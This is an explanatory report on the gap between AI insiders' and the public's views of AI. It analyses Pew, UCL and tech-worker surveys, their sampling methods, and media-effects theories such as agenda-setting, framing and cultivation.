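# How people in the technology industry and the general public see AI, and how news coverage affects the difference

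## What is being compared, and how news can affect opinion

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that normally requires human thought, such as writing a letter, reading a medical scan or steering a car. People who build, fund or study AI tend to expect more good from it than the general public does. In 2024 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked both groups what effect AI would have on the United States over the next 20 years. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56% of AI experts expected a positive effect, compared with 17% of American adults.

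From here on, "the gap" means the difference, in percentage points, between the share of insiders and the share of the public who give the same answer to the same question. In this case it is 39 points. News coverage is one obvious explanation, since most people know AI's larger effects only second-hand, and stories about lost jobs or machines escaping human control are easy to find. But some of the gap could also come from who answered or exactly what Pew asked, which are unrelated to the news.

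### Who the insiders are

An insider is anyone whose work is to build, fund, sell or research AI. That covers people in very different positions.

AI researchers at companies such as OpenAI and Google train the systems and see them before anyone else. Their pay depends on the technology doing well. AI academics work on the same technology at universities, usually with less at stake in any one company, and some of them specialize in studying its harms. Pew's experts include both groups, which differ widely on some questions. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of the university experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of the experts in private business. A sample with many professors is therefore a poor guide to what the industry thinks, at least on that question.

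Tech workers are a much larger group, made up of everyone who works for a technology company, in any role, whether or not the company makes AI. A programmer at a company that makes phone games is a tech worker but may know little about training language models. She may also have more to fear from AI than most people, because about half or more of both the experts and the public told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs for software engineers.

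Founders, executives and investors are another group. There are few of them, but journalists quote them often, and they own part of the companies they discuss. A chief executive speaking to an interviewer is also addressing customers, regulators and shareholders. Even a warning about how powerful AI will become can promote it.

### What they are optimistic about

Dana is an invented accountant. She thinks AI will speed up the search for new drugs, so she expects it to be good for society. She expects to gain from it herself, because it already does the dullest part of her week. About jobs she is gloomy: her firm used to hire six trainees a year and now hires two. And she puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in twenty, which frightens her. (By catastrophe she means what researchers call existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over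 the future.)

Dana would count as an optimist in a poll that asked only about society, and as a pessimist in one that asked only about jobs. An engineer at an AI company could give the same four answers as she did. Comparing insiders' hopes for medicine with the public's fears about jobs can therefore show a gap even between people who give the same answers to every question.

Real survey answers differ in the same way. Among the experts Pew surveyed, 56% expected AI to be good for the country and 76% expected it to benefit them personally, a 20-point difference within the same group and questionnaire.

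People can worry about a catastrophe without thinking it likely. In September 2026 Quinnipiac University asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI could threaten human survival, and 73% were somewhat or very concerned. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, written for the data publication Our World in Data, Roser (2026) takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That seems right, but the poll doesn't show how large they think the risk is. The 73% would include Dana, and might include someone who puts the chance at one in two or at one in a thousand. The figure therefore can't be compared with a researcher's estimate that the chance is 5%.

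### How pollsters find people to ask

To learn about a whole country from a few thousand answers, a pollster needs a probability sample, in which nearly everyone had a known chance of selection. Pew writes to households chosen at random from a Postal Service address file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It invites the adult with the next birthday in each household to join a panel that takes surveys regularly, and 5,410 panel members answered the 2024 questions about AI. Pew then weights the answers. If graduates make up too much of the sample, for example, each graduate's answers count for a little less.

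This is good practice, but the sample can still be unrepresentative because many people ignore the invitation or later leave the panel. Pew Research Center reports a cumulative response rate of 3% in the study's methodology. Weighting can correct an imbalance in education, race or party, but it can do little about unmeasured traits, such as a general dislike of new gadgets.

An opt-in sample consists of people who chose to take part, typically by signing up to an online panel. Roser left all such polls out of his comparison because they can be badly wrong. In one of them, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the same question to its own panel, only 3% did. That 17-point error is nearly half the size of the 39-point gap.

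Researchers who survey insiders often have to rely on an opt-in sample or an improvised substitute, because a probability sample must be drawn from a list and no list of people who work on AI exists. Companies know their own staff but have no reason to give pollsters the names. There is no professional register either, because AI work, unlike medicine, does not require a licence, and a job title like "engineer" does not show whether someone works on AI.

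As a substitute, Pew collected the names of everyone who had presented or published at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, a mixture of research meetings and trade shows, and removed those who lived abroad. That left 8,377 people. Pew found email addresses for 7,933 of them and got 1,013 answers, about one in eight. Company staff who never publish or speak at conferences, surely most of them, could not be selected. Where this report cites Pew's figures, "AI expert" means someone on this list who replied.

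Pew also could not weight the experts' answers, because nobody knows the true makeup of the field. The results therefore represent only those who responded, as the researcher Brian Kennedy explains in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* about the study. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country, so the overall figure of 56% depends on a sample of roughly three men to every woman. With equal numbers it would have been about 50%. The 3.1-point margin of error that Pew gives for the experts accounts for chance in sampling, but not for differences between the makeup of the sample and that of the field.

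### What a middle answer does

The Pew question that journalists quote most often asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or "equally concerned and excited" (Pew Research Center, 2025). A great many people choose the third answer.

In Pew's survey of June 2026, 37% of respondents said they were equally concerned and excited about AI, while 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited. Quinnipiac asked in March 2026 whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said harm and 34% said good. Roser compares these with three other American probability surveys and finds more negative than positive answers in all five. The negative share is similar in the Pew and Quinnipiac polls, but the positive share is nearly four times as large in Quinnipiac's. The comparison is rough, since the wording differs and Quinnipiac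 interviewed by telephone, but it suggests that most people who give the middle answer would choose the positive one if they had to pick a side.

Some people who choose a middle answer may have no view at all. *Middle alternatives revisited*, a study of how such answers work, describes a common suspicion among question designers that a mid-point attracts people without an opinion, and people who lean one way but don't want the effort of deciding. In Pew's 2024 surveys, about 38% of both the experts and the public gave neither of the two outright answers. The same answer may still mean different things in the two groups, because an expert who answers "equally" has perhaps weighed the matter up, while a member of the public who does so may have no opinion or may not want to decide.

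### How news could widen the gap

News can create or widen a gap between insiders and the public only if the two groups see different coverage or react differently to the same coverage. If a month of bad headlines lowered optimism by five points in both groups, the gap would not change. Media researchers have proposed several ways coverage could affect opinion, and each has different implications for the gap.

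Agenda-setting is the idea that the more news coverage an issue gets, the more important people think it is. McCombs and Shaw tested this during the 1968 American presidential campaign and published the result in 1972 as *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. They interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote, and asked them what the main issues were, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also coded the political coverage in the newspapers, magazines and television news that served those voters. The correlation between how much the media emphasized each issue and how much voters did was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match. This figure compares totals for a handful of broad issues, not what each voter read with what that voter thought.

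McCombs and Shaw accepted that a correlation was not proof, since voters and editors might have been responding to the same events. But they argued that voters had hardly any way to observe a national campaign except through the news. This argument only partly applies to AI. People have no direct experience of AI causing human extinction, so their beliefs about existential risk must come from someone's account of it. But they can see for themselves whether their own employer has stopped hiring certain workers. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) reviewed scores of later studies and found mixed but mostly supportive evidence for agenda-setting, which was strongest for issues that do not touch most people's lives directly, such as foreign policy. Agenda-setting should therefore be stronger for fear of catastrophe than for fear of unemployment.

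Agenda setting by itself doesn't make opinion more positive or negative. More coverage would make AI seem more important, but not necessarily worse. McCombs and Shaw quote Bernard Cohen's line that the press is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think *about*", which is different from telling them what to think. Coverage can then affect opinion through what Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, call priming, in which people judge by whatever comes to mind most easily. After a year of stories about layoffs, someone asked a general question about AI may answer it by thinking about layoffs. An AI engineer has other things to draw on, such as a program that worked that morning. On this account, the same coverage would change the public's opinion more than insiders', and the gap would grow most on vague, general questions.

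Framing means stressing some aspects of an issue over others, which can affect readers' opinions. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. The paper cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease threatening 600 people. One would certainly save 200 of them, and the other was a gamble that might save everyone or no one. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72% of participants chose it, compared with 22% when it was described as 400 people dying.

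A story about software that reads medical scans can be about radiologists losing work or about shorter waiting lists. But changing the frame usually changes the content too. A story about lost jobs gives readers different facts from a story about cures, and Scheufele and Tewksbury complain that researchers often call such differences "framing" when more than the presentation has changed. They also suspect that framing requires readers to pay attention, whereas exposure alone may be enough for agenda-setting. They cite work by Dennis Chong and James Druckman, who found that repeating a frame has more effect on people who know less about the subject. If that holds for AI, repeatedly framing it in terms of job losses should widen the gap between the industry and the public, mainly on questions about jobs.

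Framing could also give different parts of the public different worries. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) found in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* that right-leaning American outlets gave the most prominence to malicious use of AI, and left-leaning outlets to its social, economic and environmental harms. Yet in Pew's 2026 survey, similar shares of Democrats (56%) and Republicans (49%) were more concerned than excited about AI. Both frames are negative, so they could lead people to the same answer for different reasons, and a single question about concern would not distinguish between those reasons.

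Cultivation is a slower effect of media on how people see the world. George Gerbner and colleagues, in a chapter of Bryant and Zillmann's *Media Effects* (2002), argue that looking for the effect of a single message misses what is distinctive about television, which is years of exposure to all its content, drama and advertising as well as news. They compare heavy viewers with light viewers of similar background to see whether the heavy viewers' picture of the world is closer to the one television shows. They think the influence runs both ways, because people with certain outlooks also watch more. The differences are real but small, with an average correlation of about 0.1 over several decades of research.

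For AI, the stream would have to include all the films about rebellious machines. Heavy viewers, including insiders, should then be more fearful than light viewers of the same age and education, and the gap should change slowly. The second prediction fits badly with the American trend. When Pew first asked in 2021, people who were more concerned than excited outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one; by 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. (Pew changed the wording slightly in between, from "artificial intelligence computer programs" to "artificial intelligence (AI)".) Cultivation may have already given people a picture of dangerous machines, but something faster must have changed their opinions in those five years.

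Opinion can also influence news. Editors commission polls, and reporters look for what people are worried about. Wlezien and Soroka (2023), in *Media Reflect! Policy, the Public, and the News*, tested both directions for American spending on defence, welfare and health between 1980 and 2018, using coverage in 17 newspapers. If last year's opinion helps predict this year's coverage, even after allowing for last year's coverage and policy, then opinion probably affects the news. The same reasoning can be used to test whether news affects opinion.

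Opinion predicted later coverage, but coverage predicted later opinion less reliably. The yearly figures showed no clear effect, and when Wlezien and Soroka used only coverage from the second half of the previous year, the effect was statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. People have had decades to form views on public budgets, so news may well matter more for a subject as new as AI. But if opinion affects coverage more than coverage affects opinion, public worry should rise before coverage becomes more negative, and a run of positive stories would do little to close the gap between the public and the technology industry.

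News coverage and public opinion may also respond to the same events, without either driving the other. *The media and public opinion react to changes in economic conditions* (Soroka, Stecula and Wlezien, 2015) compares more than 30,000 articles from two big American newspapers with statistics on the economy and consumers, and finds that the press and the public both respond when the economy changes. Similarly, a wave of layoffs blamed on AI would lead to more negative coverage and make workers more worried, even if no worker read the news. In that case, people in occupations exposed to AI should become more pessimistic whatever they read. Programmers are among them, so the gap between tech workers and everyone else could shrink while the news got worse.

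## Surveys that compare AI experts with the public

The clearest way to measure the gap is to ask insiders and the public the same question at about the same time. Pew did this in 2024. That summer, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, reusing questions from British polls to compare their answers with the public's. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Loakman and Lin surveyed both groups themselves in 2025, on a much smaller scale, for *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026). Insiders were more optimistic than the public in all three studies, mainly because they expected more good from AI, but the size of the gap varied widely. The two groups hardly differed on many of the possible harms.

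### Benefits

The table shows the share of each group that gave the optimistic answer to ten of Pew's questions, as McClain and colleagues report it. Most of the questions are about the next 20 years in the United States.

| What respondents expected | AI experts | US public | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI extremely or very likely to make people more productive | 74% | 17% | 57 |
| AI more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% | 52 |
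| Positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 |
| Positive effect on the economy | 69% | 21% | 48 |
| Positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% | 40 |
| Positive effect on the country overall | 56% | 17% | 39 |
| Positive effect on school education | 61% | 24% | 37 |
| Positive effect on arts and entertainment | 48% | 20% | 28 |
| Positive effect on the news people get | 18% | 10% | 8 |
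| Positive effect on elections | 11% | 9% | 2 |

The 39-point gap between experts and the public on AI's overall effect is well below the largest gaps, which are on jobs and the economy. The gaps are smallest on news and elections, where few people in either group expect AI to have a positive effect.

Asked about AI's effect on the country, 35% of the public expected a negative one, 33% expected an equal mixture of positive and negative, and 16% weren't sure. Among the experts the figures were 15%, 23% and 6%. So only about half of the 39-point gap in optimism comes from the public being more likely to expect harm. The rest comes from their being more likely to expect a mixture or to be unsure. Uncertainty was higher on the personal question, where 43% of the public thought AI more likely to harm them than benefit them and a third weren't sure. Any explanation based on news has to account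 for this uncertainty too, because a story that convinced readers AI was dangerous would move them into the negative group but wouldn't obviously leave them unsure.

The experts also had much more experience with the technology. In 2024, 98% of them had used a chatbot, compared with a third of American adults. But even among people who had used one, 61% of the experts called it extremely or very helpful, while only 33% of the public did.

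The UCL team found a similar gap. It identified 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on a popular preprint site between January 2020 and February 2024, emailed 99,516 of them, and received 4,260 usable responses from people working in at least 92 countries. Of these researchers, 54% thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, 33% thought the two were balanced and 9% thought the risks were greater, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). In a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, 28% of the public thought the risks were greater.

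The difference was larger on a blunter question. Fewer than 1% of the researchers agreed that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public. This comparison is less exact than Pew's because it compares researchers worldwide in 2024 with the public in Britain in 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial difference between the answers of researchers based in Britain and those of the others, which addresses the difference in location but not the year between the surveys.

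They also summarize a 2025 study by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard, who grouped 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by the risks and benefits they saw. The most common type among the scientists, at 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of the scientists were positive, compared with 4% of the public, and 10% were sceptical, compared with 25%. Most of the others had no clear leaning. If "positive" means seeing high benefits and low risks, and "sceptical" means the reverse, about half of each group saw high risks (50% of the scientists and 47% of the public), but 62% of the scientists saw high benefits, compared with 26% of the public.

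### Harms and regulation

The answers to Pew's questions about specific worries fit this pattern, with some exceptions. Seventy percent of the experts and 66% of the public were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were that concerned about biased decisions. More of the experts expected AI to harm elections, at 61% compared with 50% of the public. Uncertainty again explains part of that difference, as 23% of the public and 9% of the experts weren't sure.

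The two groups also had similar views on regulation and on control over AI. Among the experts, 56% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far, as did 58% of the public. A majority of each group (53% of the experts and 62% of the public) had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, and majorities also had little or no confidence that companies would use it responsibly. In both groups, more than half (57% of the experts and 55% of the public) wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

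The UCL researchers and the British public also made similar choices from a list of AI's possible negative effects. Both groups put disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime in their top three. The public ranked worse customer service fourth, while the researchers ranked less social contact fourth. These results are limited evidence of agreement, because people could choose only from the harms listed, and two groups can rank harms identically even if one is far more worried about all of them.

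Pew did find that the public and the experts differed on some worries. The gap was widest on job loss, which greatly concerned 56% of the public and 25% of the experts. People losing touch with one another greatly concerned 57% of the public and 37% of the experts. Pew also found that 35% of the public thought AI was extremely or very likely to cause "major harm to humans" within 20 years, compared with 20% of the experts. That phrase covers far more than extinction, so these figures are only a rough guide to views on existential risk.

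Alarming news coverage in general does not easily explain the gap between experts and the public, because experts were just as alarmed as the public about misinformation and bias. Coverage of job loss in particular could still be part of the explanation, as could coverage of catastrophe, though the gap on catastrophe (15 points) is about half as wide as the gap on job loss (31 points).

### Jobs in general and jobs in particular

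The public was also more likely than the experts to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years (64% compared with 39%). Only 5% of the public and 19% of the experts expected more jobs, while a third of the experts thought AI would make little difference.

Pew then asked about ten occupations, asking half of each sample about five of them and the other half about the rest. The gap nearly disappears when these answers are averaged, with 45% of both groups expecting job losses. For cashiers, 73% of both groups expected fewer jobs, and for journalists, 60% of the experts and 59% of the public did. More of the public than the experts expected losses among teachers (43% against 31%) and doctors (28% against 18%). More of the experts than the public expected losses among lawyers (38% against 23%) and truck drivers (62% against 33%), the largest difference of the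 ten.

The equal averages slightly understate the difference between the two groups, because about a fifth of the public had no view on a typical occupation, compared with one in twenty experts. Among people who did have a view, the averages are roughly 55% for the public and 48% for the experts. The same calculation for the general question about jobs gives 76% and 43%. The gap is therefore 33 points when the question is about jobs in general and about eight points when it names specific occupations.

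One possible reason is that the experts expect AI to create work that isn't on the list. Another is priming, since members of the public may think of layoffs when they hear a vague question about AI and jobs, but think about what doctors do when the question is about doctors. A third is that Pew's ten occupations aren't a cross-section of the economy. Pew's figures don't show which of these reasons apply, but if priming does, news could have a large effect on what people say about jobs in general and a small one on what they say about any particular job.

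When Pew asked whether today's AI would drive someone from one place to another better than people who do it for a living, 51% of the experts said it would, compared with 19% of the public. The experts also rated AI more highly than the public did at customer service and loan decisions, but not at songwriting, where both groups rated it poorly. People who believe AI is more capable may expect it to do more good but also to replace more jobs. For truck driving, the second effect seems to be stronger, so the gap between experts and the public is more than a difference in optimism.

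### The 3% who named existential risk

The UCL team also asked the researchers it surveyed to write down their biggest worry about AI, and 3,718 answered. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was at 3.4%, which the team usually gives as 3%. Karanam, the team member who did most of the sorting, wrote an article about the results titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, with the subtitle "Our survey suggests not".

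But a person's main worry can differ from what she thinks is likely. Dana, the accountant in the earlier example, is frightened by a one in twenty chance of catastrophe. Asked for a single worry, she might still write "jobs", because she has watched her firm cut back on trainees. A researcher who thought there was a one in ten chance of extinction could write "misinformation" for a similar reason, or because she works on it. Someone else might think extinction very improbable and name it anyway, because nothing could be worse. The 3% is therefore consistent with most researchers taking the risk seriously or with most dismissing it.

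O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately avoided asking for probabilities. They criticize an earlier survey of 2,778 AI researchers for asking for them, arguing that this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and conceals how uncertain and divided they are. The criticism has some merit, but it means their own data can't be used to determine how likely researchers think a catastrophe is.

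The 3% figure for existential risk also depends on how the team defined its categories. Another 4.0% worried about alignment and control, meaning whether AI will do what people want and remain under their authority. Smaller categories covered advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and humans losing their power to act (1.0%). Adding all of these to existential risk gives at most 12%, which is more than malicious use alone. But combining malicious use with misuse, overuse and uncritical use gives nearly 25% of the answers. However the answers are grouped, most researchers named something other than losing control of AI. Karanam accepts that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", and adds that it was about the same in universities and in industry.

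The 3% figure also doesn't measure a gap between researchers and the public, because the team had no public answers to the same open question. Nor is it comparable with the 73% of Americans who told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The 3% named their worry unprompted, ahead of all others, while Quinnipiac's respondents agreed to one that an interviewer had just read out. A researcher could easily agree to a worry when asked about it without naming it first in an open question.

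### Whether the public simply knows too little

*Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's report and the first on the UCL survey, describes AI researchers as tending towards a "deficit model" of the public. A researcher named Modhvadia explained to the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* that this means they attribute low trust in AI to low knowledge of it. In the open question, 5.4% of researchers named the public's misunderstanding of AI as their main worry, more than named existential risk. Researchers in companies were more likely than other researchers to agree that the public worries too much.

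McClain and colleagues provide some support for this. In Pew's survey, 79% of the experts thought Americans interact with AI several times a day or almost constantly, but only 27% of Americans said they did. Either the experts overestimate how often other people encounter AI, or many people use things like recommendation systems without thinking of them as AI. In the second case, people may be overlooking some of AI's benefits.

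O'Donovan and colleagues doubt that people mistrust AI because they know too little about it, and point out that social research on other technologies has found this explanation flawed. The agreement over the top three harms is only modest evidence against it, since people can learn the names of the harms from the news without knowing much about what AI can do. A better reason for doubt is that the experts' own knowledge doesn't seem to make them trusting. In Pew's survey, 55% of experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, nearly as many as among the public (59%). Tech Brew reports that four in ten of the UCL researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed.

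If the deficit model is right, people should become more optimistic about AI as they learn more about it. Surveys that question each person only once can't show whether this happens.

### A gloomier result from 2025

Loakman and Lin found much less optimism in both groups. They surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners, who were AI academics and industry professionals. Among the public, 83% thought AI's present effect on society was negative, as did 46% of the practitioners. For the longer term, such as the next ten years, 77% of the public and 51% of the practitioners were negative, while only 10% of the public and 33% of the practitioners were positive. That 23-point gap in positive views compares with 39 points in Pew's survey.

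How Loakman and Lin recruited participants probably explains much of this. They used email lists at a British university, social media, Reddit, industry contacts and a survey-exchange site, and encouraged participants to pass the survey on. The sample was opt-in, and people who are angry about AI have more reason to answer than people who rarely think about it. The survey also included few practitioners. Even a random sample that small would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and the rise from 46% to 51% amounts to about four people.

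Answers to a question about training data suggest that Loakman and Lin's public sample was unusually hostile. Only 4% of the public sample favoured letting companies train AI on publicly available material without explicit consent, compared with Tech Brew's figure of 20% for the British public. Among the practitioners, 31% were in favour, close to the one in four UCL researchers who would allow training on any public text or images. The wording differed between surveys, and "without explicit informed consent" makes the practice sound worse, but Loakman and Lin's two groups read the same words, and only the public's answers were far from those in the other surveys.

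Other differences between the surveys may explain the practitioners' gloom about society. Loakman and Lin's respondents were mostly European, while all of Pew's lived in the United States. Loakman and Lin's respondents also answered in 2025, and their views may have darkened since Pew's survey. Pew offered the answers "equally positive and negative" and "not sure", and 29% of its experts chose one of these. Loakman and Lin used a five-point scale labelled only at the two ends, so some people with mixed feelings may have chosen the negative side of the middle. The rest of their questionnaire dealt with copyright, art and machine consciousness, and respondents who had just been thinking about artists' work being taken without permission might well have judged AI more harshly.

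Loakman and Lin complain that Pew's use of a survey panel creates "a substantial response bias". Panel members may differ from people who refuse to join, but Pew at least chose whom to invite at random, and its figures are a much safer guide to how many people hold each view. Loakman and Lin's survey is more useful as a warning about insiders. It shows that one can find a group of people who work on AI, without looking especially hard for critics, in which about half think AI is harming society. They suggest that some of these practitioners stay in the field to steer it in a better direction.

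Another oddity is that about 30% of Loakman and Lin's public sample, or about 64 people, worked in technology outside AI. They would count as insiders only on a very loose definition. The study found no statistically significant difference between them and the rest of the public. The group was small enough that a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed, but the result gives no sign that working in technology is enough to make someone optimistic about AI.

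### Who is missing, and how old the answers are

These surveys provide little evidence about the staff of AI companies. Of Pew's experts, 66% worked at a college or university and 21% at a private company, and 40% were students. A doctoral student with a single conference paper could count as an expert. In the UCL survey, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. Loakman and Lin's sample included 33 industry professionals before they removed people who rated their own knowledge of AI too low.

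*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which compares AI researchers and the public on whether AI could have experiences of its own, has the same limitation. It recommends surveying the people who develop the most advanced systems, because its own sample was more general. The 39-point gap is between the American public and a largely academic group, and it could be wider for company staff, because the company employees Pew surveyed were somewhat more positive than the academics.

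The expert answers are also old. Pew finished collecting them in October 2024 and the UCL team in July 2024, before the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Better systems may since have raised experts' hopes, their fears, or both.

Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's yearly AI Index, reports that 73% of experts and 23% of the public expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. The figures are 69% and 21% for the economy, and 84% and 44% for medical care. These are Pew's 2024 results, identical to the percentage point, so they can't show that the gap was still there in 2026.

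The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI was 51% in August 2024 and 52% in June 2026. Any large change in the gap between experts and the public on that question over this period would therefore be due to a change in the experts' views.

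## Surveys of tech workers, founders, executives and investors

Most of the experts Pew and UCL questioned were academics. People in companies have answered other surveys, but their answers are harder to compare with the public's because many of the questions are about the respondent's own career and most of the samples are small or opt-in. These surveys can still show how much optimism varies with a person's position in the industry.

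### How tech workers feel about AI at work

The Tech Worker Sentiment Survey is a yearly survey of readers of Lenny Rachitsky's newsletter for people who build software products. Rachitsky and the researcher Noam Segal have run it since 2025. *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026) reports the second round. Segal puts the sample at "about 6,000 people" in a podcast transcript, StationLM's *How tech workers actually feel about AI in 2026* (2026). Respondents work in product management, engineering, design, research, marketing and other roles.

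The survey used an opt-in sample. Its five-minute online form, *Tech Worker Sentiment 2026*, offered respondents the raw data as thanks. Readers of a newsletter that gives subscribers free access to AI products may well like AI more than most tech workers do, but people who are miserable at work also have a reason to respond. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the whole industry, though comparisons between groups within the sample are somewhat safer.

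The main question about AI was how working with it had changed the way respondents saw themselves as professionals. Forty-nine percent chose "amplified", meaning able to do more and do it better. Another 27% chose "redefined", described on the form as neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. Fourteen percent felt "destabilized", 5% "diminished" and 3% unchanged.

Only 19% chose one of the two negative answers. People who felt better off outnumbered them by more than two to one, and over a quarter of the sample took neither side. These figures don't fit very well with Segal and Rachitsky's description of a workforce splitting in two, one half amplified by AI and the other shaken by it.

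They also found that this question predicted career optimism better than role, seniority and company size combined. People who described themselves as amplified were about 1.55 standard deviations more optimistic than those who described themselves as diminished (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread). The difference between founders and executives, taken together, and everyone else was 0.56. But the first comparison is between the two ends of a scale, and one end is 5% of the sample. It also doesn't show that AI made anyone optimistic, because people who already think their careers are going well are more likely to describe themselves as amplified.

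Most respondents had mixed feelings about AI in their work. Asked to tick every emotion that applied, 77% picked at least one positive and one negative. That is easy to do on a long list, since the average respondent ticked more than five emotions and a pair like "curious" and "tired" would count. By a stricter measure, 51% ticked the option of holding positive and negative feelings at once.

Far more respondents felt excited (64%) than hopeful (33%). A programmer can be excited by what a tool does without expecting things to turn out well. This matters for reading other polls, because in its best-known question Pew asks whether people are more excited or more concerned.

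Segal and Rachitsky sorted respondents into four types by the emotions they ticked: energized (41%), conflicted (35%), disoriented (12%) and resentful (12%). Everyone in the resentful group had ticked that they felt pressured to use AI. One director of product wrote that workers hear they must use AI or lose their jobs, "and then people get fired anyway".

### What changed in a year

The first round of the survey, *How tech workers really feel about work right now* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2025), found that 54.8% of more than 8,200 respondents were optimistic about the future of their careers and 33.3% were pessimistic. A year later, 48.7% were optimistic, and the share who were at least moderately burned out had risen from 44.7% to 55.7%.

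With samples this large, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than two points, but a change in who chose to answer easily could. The second sample was about a quarter smaller than the first, and if contented readers were the ones who didn't answer, average optimism would fall even if nobody had become less optimistic.

It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the fall. In 2025 Segal and Rachitsky asked respondents a second question, about the future of their job function "in light of the rise of AI", and 58.5% were optimistic. That was slightly more than the share who were optimistic about their careers in general, so mentioning AI did not obviously make people less optimistic.

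These results don't measure what tech workers expect AI to do to society. Two questions in the 2026 survey went slightly beyond respondents' own prospects, and the answers to both were less positive.

One question asked how likely people were, on a scale from 0 to 10, to recommend a career in their role to a friend starting out today. Segal and Rachitsky say that 53% would steer a newcomer away, including a third of those who were optimistic about their own careers. "Steer away" is probably too strong, because they report the results as a net promoter score, a market research measure that normally counts every answer from 0 to 6 as negative. Someone who gave a lukewarm 6 would be among the 53%. Still, several respondents wrote that they expected to be safe themselves but feared for younger people. Surveys of the public often find the same difference between how people see their own prospects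 and how they see everyone else's, and Pew found it among the AI experts it surveyed.

The other question asked for one sentence on the state of the tech industry, and about 70% of respondents wrote one. Around three in ten of them described change, chaos or uncertainty, and one in six said the industry was moving too fast to keep up with. Hype or a bubble came up in 12% of the answers, and excitement or opportunity in 11%. Even among the comments about chaos, as many were positive as negative (37% each).

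### Founders, designers and user researchers

Founders were the most optimistic group in both years. In 2026, 71% of them were optimistic about their careers, 22 points more than in the sample as a whole. Only 15% were anxious about their job security, compared with 51% of researchers. (These are user researchers, who study how customers use a product. They are not the AI scientists of the earlier surveys.)

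User researchers were also among the most likely to fear losing their job to AI (36%), just behind people in data and analytics (38%). Designers were the most likely to feel overwhelmed by the pace of change (63%) and to feel tired (61%). Segal, a user researcher, writes that his colleagues spent years trying to get a say in decisions and now see AI taking over their work.

The founders' lead is probably overstated. As Segal and Rachitsky point out, they surveyed only current founders, and most startups fail. Founders whose companies had failed would presumably have been less optimistic. Nearly half of the current founders (47%) were at least moderately burned out, and on balance they would not recommend their own path. Segal and Rachitsky attribute the founders' optimism mainly to ownership and control over their work.

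Willingness to recommend the job rose with rank. The net promoter score, which measures this willingness on a scale from −100 to 100, was −49 among senior and staff-level employees without management duties, −23 among vice-presidents and −5 among founders. Early-career workers were the most likely to feel unsettled by AI, at 27%, yet they were among the more optimistic about their careers. These answers are compatible, since people can be unsure what their job involves now and still expect their career to go well.

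At companies with more than 10,000 employees, 23% of respondents felt destabilized, compared with 15% at companies of ten people or fewer. Those figures probably include people who felt diminished, because only 14% of the whole sample chose "destabilized" itself. People at small companies were also less burned out and less worried about layoffs, and more of them thought AI was helping them. The founder effect may again explain some of this, since founders make up a larger share of the staff at small companies.

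These differences complicate any comparison with the public. A survey of "the tech industry" would find a wide gap with the public if it happened to reach many founders, but might find very little if it reached many designers at large companies. Readers who mostly see founders quoted could easily think the industry is more confident about AI than it is.

### Why more people fear layoffs than fear AI

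Segal and Rachitsky found that 41% of respondents were at least moderately worried about being laid off in the next year. Only 22%, however, selected "losing my job to AI" from a list of worries about what AI might do to their careers. More selected having to do more for the same pay (51%), an unsustainable pace (46%) and a decline in the quality of their work (41%).

Segal and Rachitsky conclude that people fear layoffs but mostly don't blame AI for them. About half of the respondents said AI was replacing parts of their job to at least a moderate extent, but they were hardly more worried about layoffs than the rest (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship).

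Some of the difference comes from the format of the two questions. The 41% includes everyone who chose "moderately" or above on a scale, while the 22% are those who picked job loss from a list. Only 20% were very or extremely worried about layoffs, close to the 22%.

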